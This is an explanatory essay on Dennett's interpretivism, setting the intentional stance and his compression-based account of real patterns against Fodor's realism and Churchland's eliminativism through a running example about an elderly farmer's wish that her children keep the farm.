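# The intentional stance and real patterns: a middle position on whether beliefs and desires are real

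## The question: are beliefs and desires real, and why it matters for values

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a person believes or wants something when attributing that belief or desire is the correct way to make sense of what the person does. On this view, the brain need not contain a separate state for each belief or desire. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) developed the best-known version, which rests on the intentional stance, a way of predicting things by treating them as rational agents, and real patterns, the regularities that make such predictions come out right. Interpretivism is a middle position between the view that beliefs and desires are states inside the head and the view that they don't exist.

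The dispute can affect ordinary decisions. Suppose an old woman, Ruth, has put the family farm in her children's names and asked them not to sell it. A buyer has now made a good offer. Most of the children think selling would be sensible, but they are inclined to refuse because their mother wants the farm kept. Neuroscientists with far better tools than today's then map Ruth's whole brain and find nothing that corresponds to this wish. Her brain is healthy and active, but its parts and processes do not sort into wishes at all. Did Ruth ever have a wish for her children to respect?

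The children give weight to her words because they take them to express what she wants, not merely because she said them. If she had spoken the same sentence while reading a part in a play, nobody would turn down a buyer over it. The children think people should give weight to what others want, and this preference-respecting value seems to require that people really have wants.

### Folk psychology

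Philosophers use the term *folk psychology* for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by what they believe, want and intend. Ruth's children rely on it constantly. They expect her to be upset by a "for sale" sign and to ring the lawyer if she hears a rumour, and they would be astonished if she congratulated them on the price.

The practice works so well that people rarely notice it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* quotes an example from Fodor, the American philosopher who did most to defend the reality of beliefs. A stranger telephones from Arizona to ask whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes and names his flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, he arrives at the airport and the stranger is there to meet him. If Fodor fails to appear, the airline is more likely to be at fault than folk psychology.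 In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) grants that people also use folk psychology to sympathise with one another and to make sense of their own feelings, but he thinks all of this depends on its power to predict. Without that power, he writes, human activity would be "just so much Brownian motion", like the random jiggling of pollen grains in water.

The central terms of the practice, such as "believe" and "want", name what Bertrand Russell called *propositional attitudes*, mental states whose content can be stated in a that-clause. Ruth believes that the barn roof leaks, hopes that her grandson will take over the herd, and desires that the farm stay in the family. The attitude is the believing, hoping or desiring. The content is whatever follows "that", and it determines what would make a belief true or satisfy a desire. Different attitudes can have the same content, since Ruth can want the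 farm to stay in the family and also doubt that it will. The exact content of her desire matters to her children, because leasing the fields to a neighbour would be consistent with her wanting the land to stay in the family but not with her wanting the family to go on working it.

Does a practice like this amount to a theory? The philosopher Paul Churchland argues that it does, and Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, makes the case by setting its principles beside a law of physics. Put informally, the two look like this:

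- For any object *x*, mass *m* and force *f*: if *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- For any person *x* and propositions *p* and *q*: if *x* desires that *p*, believes that if *q* then *p*, and is able to bring it about that *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, *x* brings it about that *q*.

The psychological law has slots for propositions and relies on their logical relations, just as the physical law has slots for numbers and relies on their arithmetical relations. If *p* is "the farm stays in the family" and *q* is "Ruth has a word with her eldest", the psychological law predicts a telephone call. Defenders of folk psychology often accept this description of it. Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, start from nearly the same principle and also call the whole network of such principles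 a sort of common-sense theory.

If our conception of the mind is a theory, it could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces this worry to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that people may get their conception of the mind from a framework they inherit with their culture rather than from observing the mind directly. Sellars thought the framework was correct, but a few years later Paul Feyerabend thought it might be radically wrong.

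### Sentences in the head, or nothing

Dennett complains that most philosophers think this leaves only two options: beliefs must be "vindicated along with the viruses or banished along with the banshees".

Fodor chose vindication. His view is a form of *representationalism*, on which each belief or desire is an inner state that carries its content and causes behaviour. He developed it as the *language of thought hypothesis*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains it, people think in a mental language, Mentalese, whose words combine into sentences much as English words do. To believe that whales are mammals is to have a Mentalese sentence with that meaning in one's "belief box". To say that a sentence is in the box is to say that the person reasons from it and acts on it in the way typical of belief. On this view, Ruth has a sentence about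 the farm in her desire box. Fodor required an inner sentence only where a belief or desire plays a causal role, so he did not require one for the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter, which most readers have held for years without ever having had the thought.

Fodor's main argument was that the best psychological theories of the 1970s explained perception, decision and the understanding of language as computation over inner representations, and that people should accept the existence of whatever the best theories need. The hypothesis also solved the old puzzle of how one thought can cause another mechanically while the sequence still makes sense. Alan Turing had shown that a machine can manipulate symbols purely by their form and still get from true premises to true conclusions. If thoughts are inner sentences, a mind can do the same. The hypothesis also explains why anyone who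 can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John. Both thoughts use the same mental words in a different order.

Dennett raised an awkward case against this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. The designer of a chess program told him that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet the program's code contained no such statement. The tendency emerged from the rest of the computation. Fodor could reply that the program never uses a rule about its queen, so his theory never required an inner sentence stating one. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the designer's remark is still true and useful without a matching inner sentence. It is not obvious which kind of case Ruth is. Her request to the children presumably did pass through her mind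 in words, but her sixty years of attachment to a piece of land may be more like the program's tendency, with no inner sentence that states it.

Churchland defends *eliminativism*, or eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist, because the theory that posits them is false. He expects a completed neuroscience to displace folk psychology rather than explain why it was right, and his favourite comparison is with alchemy. Alchemists thought a spirit they called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt, and they attributed other properties to sulphur and two other spirits. The scheme brought some order to a working craft, but when modern chemistry arrived, chemists stopped believing in the spirits rather than discovering what they really were.

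His main reason is that folk psychology has a poor record by the standards people apply to any other theory. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how somebody catches a fly ball on the run. People today use it to explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did over two thousand years ago. It is also applied to fewer things than it once was, since people no longer explain the wind by its anger or the moon by its jealousy. Worst of all, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience are combining into a single account of the human animal, and beliefs and desires have no place in it.

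The first complaint is weak evidence that folk psychology is false, because nobody ever used Ruth's wishes to explain why she sleeps, and a theory can be right about some things without explaining everything. Churchland concedes that such failures do not yet show folk psychology to be false, and claims only that it is a serious candidate for elimination. Only the complaint about isolation bears on the farm, because it is a prediction about what neuroscientists will find.

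A popular objection holds that eliminativism refutes itself, because asserting that there are no beliefs expresses a belief. Paul Churchland answers with a parallel he credits to Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century vitalist might argue that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must lack it, and so must be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. Both arguments assume the theory under dispute. This reply blocks the quick refutation, but the eliminativist still has to explain what assertion and meaning are if they do not involve beliefs.

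*Unreal Beliefs*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski's introduction to a recent journal issue on the subject, reports that hardly anyone still defends radical eliminativism, chiefly because neither daily life nor the sciences of the mind seem able to do without belief and desire. Today's sceptics prefer milder claims, for instance that talk of belief is a useful fiction, or that beliefs exist but are not a fundamental part of how the mind works.

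### Five positions on one line

Fodor and Churchland both think that folk psychology is right only if people have inner states of roughly the right kind. Fodor expects science to find such states, even if they do not neatly match the ordinary categories of belief and desire, and Churchland expects that it will not. So if neuroscientists find no such states in Ruth's brain, both have to tell the children that there was no wish. The puzzle about the farm depends on this shared assumption, which the philosophers who take a middle position reject.

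Dennett orders five positions from the most realist about beliefs to the least. The table's labels follow his, and its last column applies each position to Ruth.

| Position | Why folk psychology predicts so well | If nothing in Ruth's brain matches the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor: "industrial-strength" realism | Inner sentences produce the behaviour | She had no such wish |
| Donald Davidson: regular-strength realism | Talk of belief measures a complicated state of the person, rather as degrees measure heat | She had the wish |
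| Daniel Dennett: mild realism | Talk of belief picks out a real pattern, visible in what people do | She had the wish, though another reading of her might be equally good |
| Richard Rorty: "milder-than-mild" irrealism | The success may be something the users of folk psychology assure one another of | People speak of her wish, and no fact beyond the practice backs them up |
| Paul Churchland: eliminativism | It is a rough tool that a better theory will replace | She had no such wish |

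Positions along the line differ on how much of the pattern belongs to the world and how much to the people describing it. They also differ on what must exist in the world for "Ruth wants the farm kept" to be true. Fodor thinks it must be a structure in the brain, while Davidson and Dennett think it must be a pattern in how Ruth is disposed to behave. These two disagree about rival interpretations. Davidson thinks two good interpretations of one person differ only as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, while Dennett thinks they can disagree in substance with nothing to settle which is right. As Dennett reads him, Rorty thinks the pattern belongs only to the people describing it.

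These philosophers differ little on how well folk psychology predicts behavior. Even Churchland called it "a marvelous intellectual achievement". Rorty may be an exception, and Dennett challenges him by comparing folk psychology to astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns to find in events. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrology's patterns, only by selling them. Predictions based on folk psychology do succeed, as in the example of the man waiting at the airport in Arizona.

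Dennett and Churchland have much in common. Both doubt that the brain contains a distinct, sentence-like item for each belief. Both suspect that beliefs seem distinct because people have to report a tangled inner state in separate words. They disagree about what follows. Churchland concludes that these reports describe nothing real, while Dennett concludes that they are rough but useful measurements of something real.

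Dennett had already sketched this combination ten years earlier in *True Believers* (1981), which contrasts two pictures of belief. In one, asking whether someone has a certain belief is like asking whether they have caught a certain virus. In the other, it is like asking whether they have style or talent, where a sensible reply begins with "it all depends on what you're interested in". Philosophers generally suppose that they must choose between them, but Dennett thinks each is partly right. He holds that belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can detect it only by adopting a certain strategy of prediction and seeing whether it works.

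Critics question whether this position is stable or just avoids the question. Churchland imagines an alchemist who, faced with modern chemistry, says that being "ensouled by mercury" never meant containing a spirit, only being shiny and melting under heat. Many things then count as ensouled by mercury, but the alchemist has saved only the word. An interpretivist who says that wanting the farm kept is a matter of how Ruth behaves, whatever her brain is like, has to save more than the word "want". Those on Fodor's side object that a pattern in behaviour seems the wrong sort of thing to *cause* behaviour, yet people ordinarily suppose that Ruth picks up the telephone because of what she wants. In 1991 Dennett claimed only that his mild realism was "quite possibly right", because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler patterns.

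A value such as "respect what people want" has a *referent* if there is something in the world for it to be about. If Dennett is right that Ruth's wish is a real pattern in what she says and does, then the value has a referent in her case. Her children would still need to know whether the pattern is definite enough for them to work out what respecting it would involve, and whether a pattern of that kind could give anyone a reason to turn down a buyer. A defence of the middle position would not automatically answer these questions.

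## The intentional stance: predicting by attributing beliefs and desires

Dennett's middle position depends on the success of a method of prediction that reveals beliefs and desires. He explains this method by comparing it with two others, and calls all three stances.

People who take the *physical stance* predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A cook does this when working out what will happen to a pot left on the burner. People who take the *design stance* ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. Dennett points out that almost anyone can look at an alarm clock and say when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight. Such predictions are reliable only while the clock is working properly, so predicting how it will behave when full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

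People who take the *intentional stance* treat the thing as a rational agent and predict that it will do what its beliefs and desires make reasonable. "Intentional" here refers to the way beliefs and desires are *about* something, as Ruth's wish is about a farm, and does not mean "on purpose". Dennett takes this technical sense from the philosopher Franz Brentano.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to show that all three stances can apply to a single object. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing the electrical energy through the machine, though Dennett calls this "a pointless and herculean labor". The opponent could also work through the program's instructions, but by 1971 the best programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The practical method is to work out the best move, given the rules, the aim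 of winning and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it.

Each shortcut adds a risk of error. A design-stance prediction fails if the machine breaks down. An intentional prediction can also fail when the machine works as designed, because its designers may have built a poor player. People can switch stances to suit their purposes, so the computer's opponent, programmer and repairman may each prefer a different one. Dennett adds that an opponent is free to refuse to take the intentional stance toward the computer and "accept its checkmates".

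### The strategy step by step

Suppose the buyer sends a surveyor to measure the farm's lower field on Thursday morning, and nobody warns Ruth. Her daughter Anne wonders what Ruth will do.

Anne begins by treating Ruth as rational, probably without noticing. In Dennett's account, a predictor first assumes that a person is perfectly rational, meaning that she believes everything that follows from her beliefs and never believes a contradiction. The predictor then assumes less rationality as the evidence requires. Beliefs have infinitely many implications, but Anne needs only the few that matter on Thursday morning.

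She next works out what Ruth ought to believe. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. Ruth's kitchen window looks onto the lower field, so she will believe that a man with a tripod is standing in it. She won't have a belief about how many fence posts he has walked past. Dennett says he rarely knows the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers in a room, though he could easily count. When something does matter, people apply the rule strictly. A man who watched somebody load a gun will struggle to convince anyone that he didn't know it was loaded.

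The rule attributes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs, which need a special account of how the person came to hold them. Suppose Ruth's son told her last week that the council was about to widen the lane. She'll probably take the surveyor for a council man. That belief is false, but she reached it from true ones: that her son said so, that he is seldom wrong about such things, and that he wasn't lying. Dennett concludes that most of anyone's beliefs are true. Even the ancient philosopher Democritus, whose physics we may suppose was entirely false, had countless true beliefs about such things as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

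Anne then attributes the desires Ruth ought to have. Dennett's basic list is survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment, which nobody needs a further reason to want. He adds whatever the agent believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Keeping a particular farm is not on the basic list, but Anne attributes that desire to Ruth because of how Ruth has lived and what she has said. People can state desires far more specific than anyone could otherwise guess. Since Ruth wants to keep the farm, she will also want to know what the man is doing.

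Finally, Anne predicts what Ruth will do. If Ruth thinks the man comes from the council, she'll walk down and ask how much of the verge the council is taking. If she has heard nothing about the lane, she'll suspect a sale and ring the lawyer.

Neither prediction specifies Ruth's words or which hand she will use to pick up the telephone. Dennett thinks this lack of detail is part of the strategy's strength. People can often predict that a politician will side with the unions against the party, even though nobody can predict the politician's exact words. In chess, the strategy narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that the player has some reason to make.

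We can also build long chains of such predictions. If the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, almost anyone could foresee a Cabinet meeting, his suspension, a news conference, editorials, and letters responding to the editorials. Dennett thinks no practical extension of physics or biology could predict that sequence.

The strategy works on animals that can't speak. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, people know which way it will go, even if they know nothing about experiments on mice. Dennett also finds uses for the strategy with much simpler things, such as apple trees and lightning. A gardener in a place with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". An electrician who told him how to protect a water pump from lightning said that it always "wants" the best path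 to the ground but can be tricked into taking another.

### What it is to be a believer

Dennett admits that this is a mixed collection, and that some of the attributions are only useful metaphors. One might expect him to separate the things that really have beliefs from those that people merely treat as if they did. He thinks that would be an endless task, and begins instead from the fact that the strategy works on all of them, at least a little. An *intentional system* is anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by this strategy. *True Believers* then makes two claims:

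- To be a believer is to be an intentional system.
- To believe that *p*, for any proposition *p*, is to be an intentional system for which *p* occurs as a belief in the best interpretation, where "best" means most predictive.

Dennett says that Ruth really believes the man comes from the council if the interpretation that best predicts her behaviour includes that belief, and that believing it involves nothing more. This holds even if nobody has worked out that interpretation. If two interpretations tie for best, there may be no fact about which is right.

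Dennett himself raised the objection that this definition may not exclude anything, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking as an example. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. The prediction is accurate, but if that is enough to make the lectern an intentional system, then everything is one.

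Dennett denies that the lectern has beliefs and desires because attributing them to it gives us no predictive power we didn't already have. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and chess computers, attributing beliefs and desires is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

This answer is awkward because what counts as practical depends on who is predicting. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely doesn't need to treat it as an agent, and a clever enough being might not need to treat Ruth as one. Dennett had made the problem worse in 1971 by defining a thing as an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it. On that definition, Ruth could be an intentional system for her children but not for her neurologist.

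By 1981 Dennett wanted to discourage that reading. He argued that adopting the stance is a free choice, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. The neurologist can reasonably choose to study Ruth as a mass of cells, but that doesn't change how well predictions based on her wishes would turn out. Similarly, Dennett says that if horoscopes predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems" as a matter of fact. As far as anyone knows, there are none. He holds that even Martians who could predict all human movements by physics alone would miss something objective if they never took the intentional stance.

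Still, the distinction doesn't explain what is wrong with the lectern, since anybody's predictions about it would succeed. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter test, which he calls the *unity condition*. It allows talk of beliefs and desires only where this unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Ruth might ring the lawyer, hide the deeds and be short with the buyer. These movements are very different, but her wish to keep the farm unites them. The lectern does only one thing, so there is nothing to unite. Bennett thinks the condition would also have kept Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are".

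Dennett suggests that an ordinary thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. Even this is too generous, because the device has no concept of a room or a boiler. At most, we can say it believes that something is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make the thing more F. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to different equipment.

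Suppose we improve the thermostat. We could give it an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. We could teach it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. We could also let it choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping on the doors. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and makes the device harder to use for anything else. A machine built to detect shivering people and compare fuel prices would be useless for controlling a train. There are therefore fewer ways to interpret its states. Eventually a single interpretation is forced on us in practice, though never in principle, and we say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

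Dennett says that there is "no magic moment" in this series at which real belief begins. Bennett's condition would set a lower limit on the series, and the word "voluminously" in Dennett's own definition might too, since an ordinary thermostat supports only a handful of predictions. But the definition gives no minimum number of predictions, and Dennett doesn't seem to want one. He adds that the differences of degree are so great that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a human works inside.

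### Are people rational enough?

Donald Davidson also tied belief to interpretation, but he started from language. He imagined a *radical interpreter* among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. The interpreter can observe that a woman accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, but can't tell what the sentence means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what it means. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, by which the interpreter assumes that the woman is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and works out her meanings from there. The sentence then probably means that it is raining. Davidson thought that a creature nobody could interpret in this way would have no beliefs at all. Dennett agrees that most of anyone's beliefs must be true, and names Davidson among the idea's supporters. But Davidson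 wanted to explain what gives words and thoughts their meaning, and he held that only creatures with a language have beliefs. Dennett wanted to explain why predictions based on belief and desire succeed, so he could attribute beliefs to the mouse as well.

Stich (2011; first published 1981) objects in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that real people are not rational enough for Dennett's strategy. Suppose an astronaut sends a spacecraft into a spin by setting the controls wrongly. He may have miscalculated, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. People rely on ordinary explanations like these when they blame or excuse one another. But a perfectly rational agent could make neither mistake, so Stich argues that the explanations no longer make sense if "belief" means what such an agent would believe.

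Desires raise the same difficulty. Brown collects spiders, which he doesn't find pretty, and spends his holiday looking for one in the Nevada desert, although he hates the heat. He isn't exactly irrational, but it is hard to maintain that he *ought* to want the spider. Similarly, it isn't true that anyone ought to want that particular farm kept, so a rule that attributes only the desires people ought to have would leave out Ruth's wish, the one her children care about.

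Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. In one, Dennett keeps the ideal of rationality. He says that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the person knows or wants, and if that keeps failing, they give up the intentional stance, as they sometimes do with the insane. Stich answers with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. He concludes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents. Dennett also appeals to evolution, which he expects to have made creatures largely rational, but Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food may acquire many false beliefs and live longer as a result.

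In his other, more flexible reply, Dennett grants that people learn a great deal from experience about one another's failings, and insists only that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". *True Believers* similarly starts from perfect rationality and revises downward. Dennett accepts that the strategy may not clearly settle what someone believes when he deceives himself or seems to believe a contradiction. In such cases, he says, there is no fact about exactly what the person believes.

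Stich prefers this reply but thinks it still gives the ideal too large a role. In his view, people measure others against themselves, which would explain why a familiar mistake is easy to describe, while a strange one makes us doubt that we have understood the person at all. Nobody would accept the excuse of a safety officer who said that he saw the red light, remembered that it meant "evacuate" and was paying attention, but never thought to order an evacuation. Stich also doubts that anyone knows what a creature "ought" to believe, such as whether a frog should believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there.

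People are undoubtedly irrational at times. In one classic experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked A, B, 1 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they needed to turn over to test the statement that any card with an A has a 1 on its other side. The answer is the A and the 2, and most people miss the 2. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels review such findings in *Delusions and Madmen* and conclude that they refute only the demand for perfect rationality, which hardly anyone makes. All the current theories of reasoning they discuss, even the most pessimistic, treat people as approximately rational across a fairly wide range of cases.

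Dennett's 1981 definition can accommodate this. The most predictive interpretation of the boy at the lemonade stand will include his weak arithmetic, because it predicts that he will give the wrong change. But the interpretation must still assume some rationality, as Dennett argued in 1971. If Anne attributes beliefs to Ruth without assuming that Ruth will draw even the obvious conclusions from them, she can't rule out Ruth's doing "something utterly stupid", so she can't predict anything.

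Smithies and colleagues reject even this minimum. They think we can conceive of whole communities of people who have beliefs that are not even minimally rational. On Dennett's definition, people whose behaviour made no sense from the intentional stance would not be believers. Smithies and colleagues disagree because they think we also know belief from the inside, as a feeling of conviction, and that somebody could have this feeling even if their behaviour made no sense to anyone else.

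## What makes a pattern real: compression, noise and prediction

If people's beliefs are the ones that the most predictive interpretation attributes to them, something about Ruth must explain why predictions based on her wishes succeed. Dennett thinks it is a pattern in her behavior. Astrologers also think they have found patterns in people's lives, so he needs a way to distinguish real patterns from apparent ones.

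Dennett had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, but critics objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, while Fred Dretske thought they were real. Dennett replies with another abstract object, his "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody has any use for it. Physicists take centres of gravity seriously because they help to represent real forces. Dennett then turns to the mathematics of randomness to explain more exactly what makes some abstract objects better than others.

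### Randomness and compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series of digits as random if the shortest computer program that prints it has about as many bits (binary digits) as the series itself. The series 01010101010101010101 can be described more briefly as "write 01 ten times", and this instruction would hardly grow if the series ran to two million digits. Twenty digits produced by coin tosses usually can't be shortened this way.

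Dennett uses the other half of this definition. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the *bit map*, which lists every item one by one. The pattern is real "whether or not anyone can concoct" that shorter description.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, uses the series 0110111001101110 as an example. He scores a description by adding the length of its rule to the number of digits the rule gets wrong. "Repeat 01 eight times" has a two-digit rule and makes ten errors, so it scores 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" scores 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the series scores 16. On this rough count, which ignores the length of the word "repeat", the second rule is the best of the three. The series also has a regularity that Gładziejewski doesn't list, and that was there before anybody pointed it out. "Repeat 01101110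 twice" gives the series exactly and scores 8, which is better than the other three.

Very few series pass Dennett's test by a wide margin. Programs are also rows of binary digits, and there are far fewer short rows than long ones, so fewer than one series in a thousand can come from a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. Sending a short name in place of a long series doesn't avoid this limit. A general system would need a different name for every possible series of that length, and most of those names would be about as long as the series.

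### The bar code

Dennett's main example is a set of six black-and-white pictures, which he calls frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. His program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along every row, which produces five black squares with gaps between them. He calls this pattern *bar code*. The program also added *noise* by changing some dots at random. The noise ratios for frames A to F are 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent (the paper is reprinted in Bedau and Humphreys, *Emergence*, 2008). More generally, noise is the part of the data that a given description of a pattern leaves unexplained.

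The bit map of any frame takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Dennett's alternative is to describe the bar code and then list the exceptions. He says that for frame D this takes far fewer than 900 bits if we encode it suitably, but he doesn't calculate how many. The following calculation is only an illustration.

The obvious way to list exceptions is to give the position of each wrong dot. A position takes ten bits, because nine bits can distinguish only 512 dots. Frame D has about nine wrong dots, which cost 90 bits. Frame B has about 90, which cost 900, so this method saves nothing even though anybody can see the bars. A better method is for the sender and receiver to number all the possible sets of 90 wrong dots in an agreed order, so that the sender has to transmit only one number. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, that number takes about 900 × *H*(*p*) bits, where *H* is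 the *binary entropy*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*H* is zero when no dot is ever wrong. It reaches one when *p* is a half, because each dot is then as unpredictable as a coin toss.

| Frame | Noise | Wrong dots (about) | Listing each position | Numbering the sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 bits | 73 bits |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 bits | 422 bits |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 bits | 730 bits |
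| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 bits | 823 bits |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 bits | 900 bits |

Describing the bar code itself might take another 40 bits. Frame B then takes about 462 bits, roughly half its bit map, and frame E takes 863. Frame F takes 940, which is more than the bit map. Dennett reaches the same verdict on F, because the description uses bits on a pattern that the exceptions then wipe out. The same program printed all six frames, but he resists the idea that F contains a bar code nobody could ever detect, because his criterion applies to the data and not to how they were made.

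Frame E saves only 37 bits, and a slightly longer description of the bar code would have cancelled the saving. But Dennett treats a frame as a window on a much larger world of data. If the window were ten times as big and the noise stayed the same, the 40 bits would still cover the bar code and the saving would grow to about 726 bits. A faint pattern may therefore be real even if it is hard to detect in a small sample. Similarly, Anne may learn little about what her mother wants from one Thursday morning, but she learns a great deal from a lifetime of them.

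Ordinary image files behave in much the same way. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces a set of six checkerboards by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, each noisier than the last. Every file is 65 kilobytes before compression, and the compressed sizes are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

Chaitin's measure is stricter than most people need, because it requires an exact copy. Dennett points out that we may only care that a frame is bar code with 25 per cent noise, in which case A and C show the same pattern. Sometimes we ignore the noise or remove it, as a copy-editor does with misprints. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, believe he was the first to make predictions that tolerate error central to an explicit account of what patterns are, but they also complain that his account lacks mathematical detail. Noise involves probabilities, which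 they think we should apply to a whole collection of possible cases, while Dennett discusses one frame at a time. The entropy calculation above fills this gap by assuming that each frame is one of many the program might have printed.

### Two bettors

A real pattern may be invisible to some observers. Dennett imagines cutting the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and replacing each group with a single symbol. The colours change every ten dots, so the groups fall out of step with the bars and the symbols look random. What people know also affects which patterns they can see. Expert chess players can accurately remember a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while beginners find both kinds of board equally hard.

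Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts the bar code pattern and accepts being wrong about a third of the time, as in frame E. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but it is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown tells Jones that the simple pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if it were an illusion.

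Suppose each bet wins or loses a dollar. Over a hundred bets, Jones can expect to make $34 and Brown $90. But if Brown's calculations take so long that Jones can place three bets for each of Brown's, Jones can expect to make $102 in the time Brown makes $90. Brown may still have the shorter description of the data. At 5 per cent noise, listing his exceptions takes about 258 bits per frame, so his description is shorter than Jones's if he can state his rule in fewer than about 600 bits. Jones's pattern would still be real, because describing the data with it also takes fewer bits than the bit map.

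Dennett thinks this trade-off between simplicity and error is everywhere in nature. Which pattern is worth using depends on how quickly we can detect it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation we can do. Evolution has often fixed the choice already. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater treats an area full of ants as a single supply of food. Engineers make a similar choice when they use Newton's mechanics even though Einstein's is more accurate. Gładziejewski thinks the observer's interests enter Dennett's account here. The best description depends on what its users need and can manage, although they don't determine how well it fits the data.

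Folk psychology resembles Jones's method. Anne can predict within seconds that Ruth will call the lawyer, and she accepts that such predictions will sometimes be wrong. A neuroscientist who could foresee some of those mistakes would be in Brown's position, but might not finish the calculation before Ruth called. Some critics think it is too generous to count both patterns as real, because data can be divided into pattern and noise in endless ways.

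### The Game of Life

The dots in a frame don't do anything, whereas beliefs and desires are supposed to explain behaviour. Dennett therefore turns to the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced to the public. Despite its name, nobody plays against anybody. Somebody sets up a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and then a fixed rule takes over. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonals. At every tick of the clock:

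- If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is.
- If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next tick.
- Otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

For example, when only three cells in a row are on, each end cell has one neighbour on, so it goes off. The middle cell has two and stays on. The cells just above and below the middle have three, so they come on. The row becomes a column, which becomes a row again at the next tick.

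This rule is the entire physics of the Life world. We can state it in 18 bits, because it needs one yes-or-no answer for each possible number of neighbours, from zero to eight, both for cells that are on and for cells that are off. Life is one of 262,144 such rules, the total given in *Evolution of Spots and Stripes in Cellular Automata* (2025). Anyone who applies the rule to every cell can predict the future perfectly. This is the physical stance without noise, and its only drawback is the amount of work.

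Some configurations can be predicted with much less work. A *glider* is a group of five cells whose shape reappears after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. To find where it will be after 400 ticks, we could apply the rule at every tick to the 25 cells in and around it, which takes 10,000 small calculations. Or we could just move it 100 cells along the diagonal. This shortcut is risky because the glider may run into something, such as an *eater*, a configuration that can destroy it in four ticks.

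Cells in the Life world stay in place and only turn on and off. Dennett asks whether gliders really move or whether there are only moving patterns of cells, and whether we should at least call those patterns real. By his criterion we should, because the description "a glider heading south-east" replaces a very long list of cells.

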